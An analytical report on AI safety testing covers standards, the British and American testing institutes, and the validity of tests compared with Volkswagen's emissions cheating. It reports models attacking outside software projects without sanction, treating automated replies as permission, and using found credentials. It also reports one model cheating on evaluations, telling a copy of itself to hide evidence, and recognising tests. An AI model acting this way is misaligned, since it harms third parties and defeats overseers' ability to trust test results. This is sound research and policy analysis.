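A model can meet an overall pass mark while failing every question about one kind of harm. Suppose a laboratory draws 1,000 questions at random from a large bank, and a model passes if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable. The test is worth running because a developer that forgot to add safeguards would probably fail. But a model could give 100 harmful answers and still pass. If 50 of the questions were about weapons, it could get all of them wrong and still score 95%. A separate pass mark for each kind of harm would solve that particular problem.

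A model that should fail can also pass by chance. If it gives acceptable answers to 89% of the whole question bank, it has about a 17% chance of passing on a random draw of questions. If the developer can test the model five times with fresh questions and needs only one pass, the chance rises to about 60%. The rules therefore need to limit retakes or count all the results together.

If a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, an attacker who asks it ten random questions from the same bank has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. With 44 questions, the chance is 99%. Someone who wants help with a weapon wouldn't choose questions at random, and would need far fewer if weapons were the model's weak area.

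The choice of attacks can matter more than the pass mark. If a standard had let an agent pass when no more than 15% of hijacking attempts succeeded, the Claude agent in CAISI's hijacking tests would have passed against the strongest existing attack (11%) and failed against the new one (81%). Lowering the limit to 12% wouldn't have changed either result. Passing is evidence that an agent can resist a determined attacker only if the testers tried at least as hard to hijack it.

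### Can standards keep up with attacks?

Standards usually take years to write, while attackers can change their methods in days. In the 1970s, NIST estimated that a new computing standard took an average of three years to develop, or five if the agency worked with an industry group, according to Choi. By then it had spent a decade developing computing standards and had published 27, most of them on simple matters such as punch cards and codes for counties.

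Recent AI standards have appeared more quickly. ETSI published the first version of its baseline as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a full European standard eight months later. It probably helped that the British code already existed and that the requirements are quite general. A standard that listed specific attacks would have been harder to agree on and gone out of date sooner.

The Code avoids part of the problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so when researchers find a better way to attack models, companies have to take it into account without waiting for a new edition. This only works if somebody can settle what the state of the art is. Otherwise, companies could face the kind of criteria creep that frustrated Orange Book vendors. A short, regularly updated list of methods that the AI Office considers adequate would give companies more certainty.

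Another answer is continuous testing. ETSI (2026) argues that a single audit is no longer enough for systems that keep changing, and specifies automated, ongoing assessment. Developers could then rerun known attacks after each update, which would help with the outdated certificates that were a problem under the Common Criteria. But CAISI's best results came from people who invented new attacks, so skilled testers would still need to attack the systems regularly.

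### Can a company comply without being secure?

Choi's main complaint about NIST is that its recent risk management frameworks avoid concrete measures and outcomes, so they aren't really standards in the usual sense. A company can follow a framework's steps, document all of them and still sell an insecure product. If the law treats following the framework as proof of reasonable care, as Ohio's does for data breaches, people harmed by the product may find it harder to win compensation.

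Choi thinks NIST adopted this approach because its earlier attempt to standardise software failed. Congress gave the agency the job in 1965, and nearly all the resulting federal standards have since been withdrawn. He also thinks developers work in such different ways that there may be no single standard of reasonable care. He wants policymakers to stop treating NIST as a shortcut for deciding who is liable, and doesn't conclude that the agency should simply write stricter rules.

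His history fits the record of computer certification fairly well. NIST's FIPS 140 has lasted, probably in part because the cryptographic devices it covers have a narrow function. Broad evaluations of operating systems did much worse. General-purpose AI models are even broader than operating systems, so a single security certificate for a model would probably mean very little.

Process requirements can still prevent some failures, such as Fiat Chrysler's long delay in dealing with the radio flaw that a penetration test had found. An AI company that must record its tests and report them to a regulator will find it harder to ignore a bad result. A process standard can also require measurements, such as how often a particular team hijacks a particular agent, even if nobody can measure the security of a model in general.

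The standards and laws mostly don't describe what makes a good test. ETSI's standard, for example, recommends testers with relevant skills but doesn't explain how a buyer could recognise them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would most improve AI security. Specifications for high-quality red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. That ranking deserves some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research organisation where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers look for bias.

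### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper mainly about military uses of AI, Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI-specific standards for a different reason. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken terms from established engineering, including "red-teaming" and "safety case", and weakened their meanings. A system can then appear to meet a demanding standard when it has met a much easier one.

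Khlaaf and Myers West draw a comparison with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop risk analysis, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear plants to at most about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the level of ordinary risks people already accept. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that engineers like Starr were supposed to measure the risks, while elected representatives and regulators decided how much risk the public should bear. They think AI companies now both measure the risks and decide how much the public should bear.

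The European texts partly support them. Under the Code, each company defines its own risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, whereas Starr's limit was a number of deaths. Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a rating such as "moderate" is acceptable. Under ETSI's standard, the company that runs a system chooses its security controls based partly on cost and its own tolerance for risk, which may well be higher than that of the customers whose data could be stolen.

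Older safety engineering doesn't offer a ready-made replacement for capability tiers. A limit on deaths per year is hard to apply when attackers can change the failure rate by finding a new method. A general-purpose model also has no single use for which anyone could calculate a yearly risk. For these models, capability tiers may be the best measure available for now, although they don't measure how likely the public is to be harmed.

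The objection about who decides is stronger than the one about numbers, since a public body can also specify which attackers companies must defend against, as the NRC does. An AI regulator could publish a minimum list of attackers, with their skills and resources, and require companies to justify assuming weaker ones. Companies would still design their own defences, as nuclear plant operators do.

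The Code already gives the AI Office some influence, because companies have to explain to it why they consider a risk acceptable. The Office therefore needs staff who can judge those explanations. The Code's drafters recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people, and complained that the Commission's hiring rules made it hard to recruit the best specialists. They cited the UK's AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, as an example of how a government could hire such specialists.

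## How do government AI testing institutes work, and what have they found?

Britain's AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, and the United States soon set up its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became CAISI later that year and, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It published most of its work under the name CAISI.

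British ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar shift in American policy, from concern about whether AI shares human values to protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

AISI's research is still broader than its name suggests. Its listed work for 2026 includes studies of what makes chatbots flatter users, how much AI speeds up common office tasks, and whether models would sabotage safety research. Some of its findings don't fit clearly under either "safety" or "security". If a model attacks outsiders on its own initiative, for example, the victims suffer a security breach even though no human attacker is behind it.

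CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

### Getting access to a model

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements and cannot order a developer to hand over a model. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

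AISI also has access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It expanded a research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. The British and American institutes have sometimes tested models jointly. In late 2024, for example, they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

Testers often need a version of a model that customers can't get. Developers may run a model behind classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests or actions. OpenAI says AISI has turned off the cyber classifiers in some tests to measure a model's underlying capability. Such tests don't measure the risk from the product on sale, so testers also need to attack the model with its safeguards on.

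Britain's access to new models briefly came into doubt in September 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI models that US authorities hadn't reviewed. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Politico revealed the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

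The earlier case was Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which AISI said no organisation outside the United States had received. The reason isn't clear. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* gives the American request as the cause, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic gave no explanation.

The White House reversed its position in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He then announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't name the others. He acknowledges in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The dispute lasted only weeks, but a British institute that tests American models evidently needs the American government's cooperation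 as well as the companies'.

### How AISI tested GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Kelly, and announced its findings on 28 September 2026. The test followed several incidents in which models in hacking exercises attacked real open-source projects outside the exercise. Open-source projects publish their code, and strangers can propose changes to it. In a supply-chain attack, someone slips harmful code into software that other people install or build into their own products. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models would attempt such attacks without being asked, in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*.

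The team had access to Astra's full chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and switched off its cyber classifiers. A language model then wrote 100 scenarios in which Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise and was given a list of networks it was allowed to attack. In each scenario, the internet appeared to be available by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed.

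Most scenarios started partway through the exercise, with a summary of what Astra had supposedly tried so far. Agents on long jobs rely on such summaries when their records grow too long to process at once. Starting there let the testers examine a late stage of the work without running all the earlier ones.

Astra had no access to real networks or projects. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers, websites and people that Astra interacted with, for up to 200 turns. This precaution made sense because agents in an earlier AISI test had acted against real people and organisations over the live internet. The testers ran each scenario five times.

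Language models scored the transcripts, and researchers checked that the scores matched their own judgement. The researchers also manually sorted the attacks by how far they got, from looking up an outside project to trying to deliver harmful code. Reviewing transcripts this way takes far more work than checking whether an agent solved the exercise, but that simpler check would miss the attacks. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, similarly told the Associated Press that an agent may book a flight correctly but make a serious mistake along the way.

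### What Astra did

Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and none for the older GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result comes from fewer scenarios. All three figures may understate how often the models would eventually have attacked, because some runs used up their budget while the model was stuck at an earlier stage, such as creating a fake identity.

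The testers had told the scenario-writing model which kinds of situation were likely to provoke this behaviour, so the 29% doesn't estimate how often Astra attacks people in ordinary use. They also suspect that Astra sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation and that this may have driven some of its attacks, though they still find the behaviour concerning.

Souly and colleagues then examined the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests. Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of these runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra always got the same automated reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

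Asking for permission is a good habit, but it offers little protection if the agent treats any reply as approval. The automated message is the default in a tool that AISI publishes and many other testers use. Changing the default to say that nobody is available to approve anything might reduce the attacks, and would be easy to try.

AISI did try another simple change, adding one line to the original instructions, which already listed the permitted networks: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." In the same ten scenarios, the number of runs with unauthorised actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate with the added line could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. That's still far too high for an agent that can reach the internet, but companies that run such agents could add the line today.

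### Did Astra get better or worse?

OpenAI drew nearly the opposite conclusion in Astra's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. It describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation based on its staff's coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has an interest in the subject, but the numbers are OpenAI's own.

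| | Test by Souly and colleagues | OpenAI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed | Internal coding tasks |
| What the testers counted | Attempts to deliver harmful code to outsiders | Flags for more serious misbehaviour |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% of runs | 34 in 54,218 tasks (0.06%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% of runs | 73 in 54,218 tasks (0.13%) |

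Both results could be right, because a model can behave better on ordinary tasks and worse in the rare situations most likely to lead to misbehavior. OpenAI's result is more useful to a company that wants help with routine programming, while AISI's is more useful to someone who leaves Astra running overnight on a difficult security problem.

In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one flagged case, Astra found a credential and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations can show.

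AISI's test gave outsiders important information about Astra. Buyers who saw only OpenAI's simulation would have thought the model had become safer in every respect that mattered. A testing institute can be useful without being better at testing than the developer, because it can examine situations the developer didn't emphasise.

### Hacking skill, safeguards and hijacked agents

AISI also measures what models could do for an attacker if their safeguards failed. Its cyber tests include 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged a 71.4% pass rate, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in at a company in 2 of 10 attempts and was the second model to finish it.

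Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do this, but too few to estimate precisely how reliably it does so. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing time changes both the measured skill and how fast the leading models appear to be improving, so a comparison between two models is fair only if the testers gave them similar limits.

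Safeguards on the leading models may delay attackers for less time than developers hope. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Anyone can download an open model and try to remove its safeguards, so a refusal by a closed model might delay a determined attacker by only about half a year. Defenders can still use that time to find and patch weaknesses.

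AISI has also attacked the safeguards directly. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces "universal jailbreaks", attacks that work across many different questions, against the best-defended systems. If a defence relies on experts needing a long time to break it, automation could shorten that time considerably, and the threat model would have to be revised.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well as a safeguard for open models of proteins, but that someone might be able to restore the missing knowledge through further training.

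Testing chemistry questions raises a different difficulty, because the same procedure can have good and bad uses. CAISI worked with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, on a benchmark of 600 such questions called DualChem. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Whether the models answered also didn't depend on the balance of risk and benefit in the way the researchers expected. The models were right only about half the time on average, and many of the questions have legitimate uses, so the results don't prove that the answers would help someone build a weapon.

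CAISI still has the clearest results on agents. Attackers succeeded against every model in its public competition, which suggests that the weakness it found in its hijacking tests wasn't limited to Claude. The competition also produced far more attacks than CAISI's small staff could have made.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of a new testing system and gives NIST only a consulting role.

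The agencies had 60 days to design a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is likely to be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The framework is meant to give defenders access to a powerful model before attackers have it.

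Thirty days is probably enough to run a finished benchmark, but it may be too short to invent new attacks or investigate strange behaviour, especially as the order sets a maximum and no minimum. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could be too brief to find some risks, and that developers could decline to take part.

The benchmark also covers only part of what the institutes test. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the framework is meant to measure whether models can carry out cyberattacks. A model might score below the threshold and still be easy to hijack. The benchmark could also identify Astra as a skilled hacker without showing that it sometimes attacks people outside the exercise.

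The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework, but it didn't publish the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

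The order explicitly avoids requiring a licence or any other approval for new models. But the Congressional Research Service mentions that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Business Standard reports that it blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer might reasonably conclude that refusing a voluntary review would be unwise. That could make the framework more effective than its text suggests, though companies would be responding to what they think officials want, because the rules aren't public.

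### Who checks the NSA?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it. Liu argues that nobody outside the process has the technical expertise and access to catch a mistake. The order's consultation requirement doesn't really solve this problem, because the officials it names all work for the government.

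The NSA's evaluation centre had a similar double role under the Orange Book, but vendors could read the criteria and argue about them. A developer may not know enough about a classified benchmark to dispute it.

The agencies have good reason to keep the test questions secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely available ones, meaning they score well without having the underlying ability. Publishing the questions would also show attackers which skills the NSA worries about. But the agencies could still publish how many questions there are, what kinds of skill they cover and how often the NSA changes the threshold.

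If the NSA sets the threshold too high, a dangerous model could reach the public without a review, and nobody outside would know that the benchmark had missed it. Setting it too low is less worrying, because the government only asks to see covered models early, and a developer loses up to a month.

Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they wouldn't depend on fees from the developers they assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

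The proposal would solve the problem that Anderson found in commercial laboratories, which compete for vendors' business. It would be less effective against government pressure. The centres rely on federal money, some of it from the department that includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to embarrass the agency. They could still catch honest technical errors, which are Liu's main concern, and Congress could ask to see any disagreements.

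### Who gets to read the results?

CAISI has also suddenly stopped releasing its reports on AI systems, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre could run more tests without publishing any of the results. The order's confidentiality rules would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a finding was withheld for security reasons or because it was inconvenient.

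Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through its partners. AISI listed a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills in July 2026, and Scale published DualChem. AISI has remained quite open, publishing at least five posts about its work in October 2026. Its Astra report names the model, gives the rates and quotes the model's reasoning, although the researchers chose the quotations by hand.

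Developers also influence what buyers see. According to Socket, OpenAI published AISI's findings in Astra's system card but left them out of its launch announcement. Far more people probably read the announcement, and a customer who read nothing else would have seen the claim that Astra was better aligned but not the most serious evidence against it.

### What have the tests changed?

The best evidence that pre-deployment testing has a direct effect is a report that AISI found several serious flaws in a model's protections against misuse for biological weapons, and that the developer fixed them before launch. But one reported success doesn't show how often developers make such repairs, or whether the repaired safeguards withstood attacks by others.

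Releases that an institute's findings stopped or delayed are harder to find. The American government did restrict two of Anthropic's releases, but neither the Congressional Research Service nor Business Standard attributes the restrictions to a CAISI test. OpenAI released Astra after AISI had tested it, and relied on classifiers to block the kind of attack that AISI had seen. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would have stopped much of the behaviour, but they ran their tests with the classifiers off, so they couldn't measure how much.

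The results may matter more to people who run AI agents than to the developers. For example, anyone can use the extra sentence about scope without waiting for a new model. CAISI's hijacking tests are also useful to companies that run agents, as a warning about how much access to give them.

Findings can also lead to no visible change because developers don't have to respond to them. A carmaker that ignored a reported flaw would risk losing its certificate under Regulation 155, while an AI company that ignores AISI mainly risks bad publicity. Because CAISI, the American centre, stays silent, companies don't face even that risk for flaws that only it has found.

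Both institutes could make their influence much easier to judge by publishing, for each flaw, the date they reported it, the date the developer fixed it, and whether the fix survived a second attack. They wouldn't have to describe the attack. NHTSA tracked Fiat Chrysler's radio repairs in much the same way.

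## How can a test stay valid when the developer or the model can recognise it?

AISI's testers suspected that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised their simulation. A test predicts how a product will behave in use only if the product behaves the same way during the test, and a product that can detect the test may behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran full pollution controls only during them, and regulators did not discover this for years.

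### How Volkswagen's cars passed

Regulators tested emissions in a laboratory, on rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stayed in place. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. One American pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles, with frequent stops. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that regulators published these conditions so that an independent laboratory could repeat the test fairly. But carmakers also learned from them exactly when their cars had to be clean.

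In 2006 Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers realised they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, and decided to cheat. The engine software ran the emission controls fully when it recognised the published speed patterns of the emissions test. On the road it reduced them, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. US law prohibits such software, known as a defeat device. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with the software in the United States.

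Keeping the controls on would have been expensive. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint by New York's attorney general, which said that Volkswagen's soot filter would then last only 50,000 miles instead of the required 120,000.

Parts in Volkswagen's cars began to fail around 2012, and its engineers suspected that even the limited time cars spent in test mode was putting extra stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only after detecting a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, which presumably stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars as an update, telling regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions. A regulator that requires companies to patch their products therefore also needs to test what the patches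 do.

### What happened on the road

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had hired them to measure emissions in ordinary driving, not to look for a defeat device. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

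| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on hills |

The two cars that exceeded the limit by the most were Volkswagens. A fault was unlikely to be the cause, because both cars passed in the laboratory and showed no fault codes. The road tests also started with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. Car B met the limit on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control, so a short road test on an easy route might have missed the problem.

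Thompson and colleagues measured the gap but did not identify its cause, and they warned against generalising from three cars. California's regulator then tested more Volkswagens and asked the company increasingly specific questions. The Department of Justice says Volkswagen's staff gave innocent technical explanations for more than 18 months.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. A week later, it told all carmakers in a letter that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices. The letter is reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). Within two months, new tests had found evidence of defeat devices in larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*. The regulators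 already suspected Volkswagen, so this doesn't show that they would have caught a carmaker with a clean reputation as quickly.

Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. It also had to test its own cars on the road with the type of equipment that had revealed its cheating. Penalties this large should deter other companies, but only if they expect to be caught, and Volkswagen had cheated for most of a decade before it was caught.

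### Did European cars get cleaner?

Volkswagen was an extreme case of a common problem. ICCT (2025) reports that when others tested more diesels, virtually all of the vehicles produced excess emissions on the road, regardless of manufacturer.

A company can exploit a predictable test without using software that detects the test. If a laboratory crash-tested only the driver's side of cars, for example, a carmaker could get a top rating by strengthening that side and leave the front passenger no safer. The car would behave identically in the test and on the road, and the company wouldn't have to lie, but buyers would be wrong to think the rating covered everyone in the car.

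The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, had been finding high road emissions from diesels since 2012, according to its *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). The Commission had been studying road tests since 2007, but new models didn't have to pass one until September 2017. They must now pass both a road test and an improved laboratory test. A later law added checks on cars already in use, including a search for defeat devices.

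The road test was lenient at first. New diesels could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, officially to allow for measurement error. Regulators cut the multiple to 1.43, and then to 1.1 in 2023.

The Joint Research Centre tested about 90 cars approved under the new rules, and all of them met the road limits. Most of the older diesels it tested far exceeded their limits, some by several grams per kilometre. With no failures among the 90 newer cars, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, though the centre chose models by risk and sales, not at random. It also helped to develop the road test, so evidence from independent testers is useful.

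TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) describes how researchers used remote sensors to measure emissions from cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023. A car has no obvious way to detect such a sensor, so the measurements are good evidence of emissions in normal driving. For years, new diesels had emitted more nitrogen oxides even as the limits tightened. After the road test took effect, their emissions fell almost to the level of petrol cars.

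The road test applies only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a carmaker could still let emissions rise outside them. It also had no effect on cars already sold. The ICCT estimated in 2025 that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions were still in use in Europe, 11 million of them with extreme levels.

### Models that have seen the questions

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A model that has seen a benchmark's answers during training can score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, and many benchmarks come from the same sources.

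SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a repair. It doesn't see the automated tests used to check the repair. OpenAI, which created this version of SWE-bench in 2024, has stopped reporting scores on it and explains why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

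OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand.

Its engineers also examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct repairs for using a different function name, while others checked for features missing from the problem description. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%.

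The best score had risen six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. Some of those solutions may have been lucky or clever. But memorisation could account for as many points as the six months of apparent progress, and nobody can separate the two from the score alone.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But leading models' scores on the public part of that test also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for flaws too. Much of the rise may be real improvement, but a public benchmark may still need checking or replacing in less than a year.

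### Choosing which scores to report

Developers can also mislead buyers with accurate scores, without training on any of the test questions. Suppose two models are equally good and luck decides which does better on each of ten benchmarks. Each developer then has about a 95% chance of winning at least three, and can report only those wins in its launch announcement.

Developers can similarly choose among test settings, and Anthropic's prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely between them. A standard can prevent most of this by naming the benchmarks and settings before the developer knows the results, and requiring the developer to publish every result. It should also require a reason for dropping a benchmark. OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified were good, but a company could use the same argument to drop a benchmark on which a competitor had overtaken it.

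### When the model games the test

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's "50% time horizon". METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

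| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model finishes within the rules, but it can underestimate the model's skill, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success measures how good the model is at getting a pass. Someone who wants working software would find that result misleading, but someone worried about models getting around controls might find it quite informative. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

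The choice also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of Opus.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's skills weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other scores OpenAI had supplied. That seems reasonable, but it means an outside evaluator whose own test has failed depends partly on the developer's tests.

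### When the model behaves better because it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. Awareness doesn't have to affect a score, since a model may recognise a maths exam and still do its best. It matters more for tests of behaviour, where a model that suspects a test might avoid doing something it would do in ordinary use.

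A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate p when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the testers will observe a rate of

p × (1 − r).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of test runs, and never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognised half of the runs as tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If it recognised 90%, the true rate is 40%. Testers can estimate the share it recognised by counting how often its written reasoning mentions a test, but a model might recognise a test without writing this down. The calculation also assumes that the model recognises tempting situations as tests no more often than dull ones, which may well be false.

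Recognising a test can also shift the result in the opposite direction, as AISI suspected had happened with some of Astra's attacks. Testers therefore can't simply adjust a score upwards for evaluation awareness, because they may not know whether it raised or lowered the score.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring because OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and shared them, which suggested that it would also detect something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents, Sol had already told another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret unless testers have another way to check whether the model was hiding something.

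### Would secret tests have worked?

Regulators would probably have caught Volkswagen with a speed pattern they had never published, since the car's software looked for the published ones. Secret questions also help against contamination, because a model can't memorise a problem that wasn't in its training data. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, although it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

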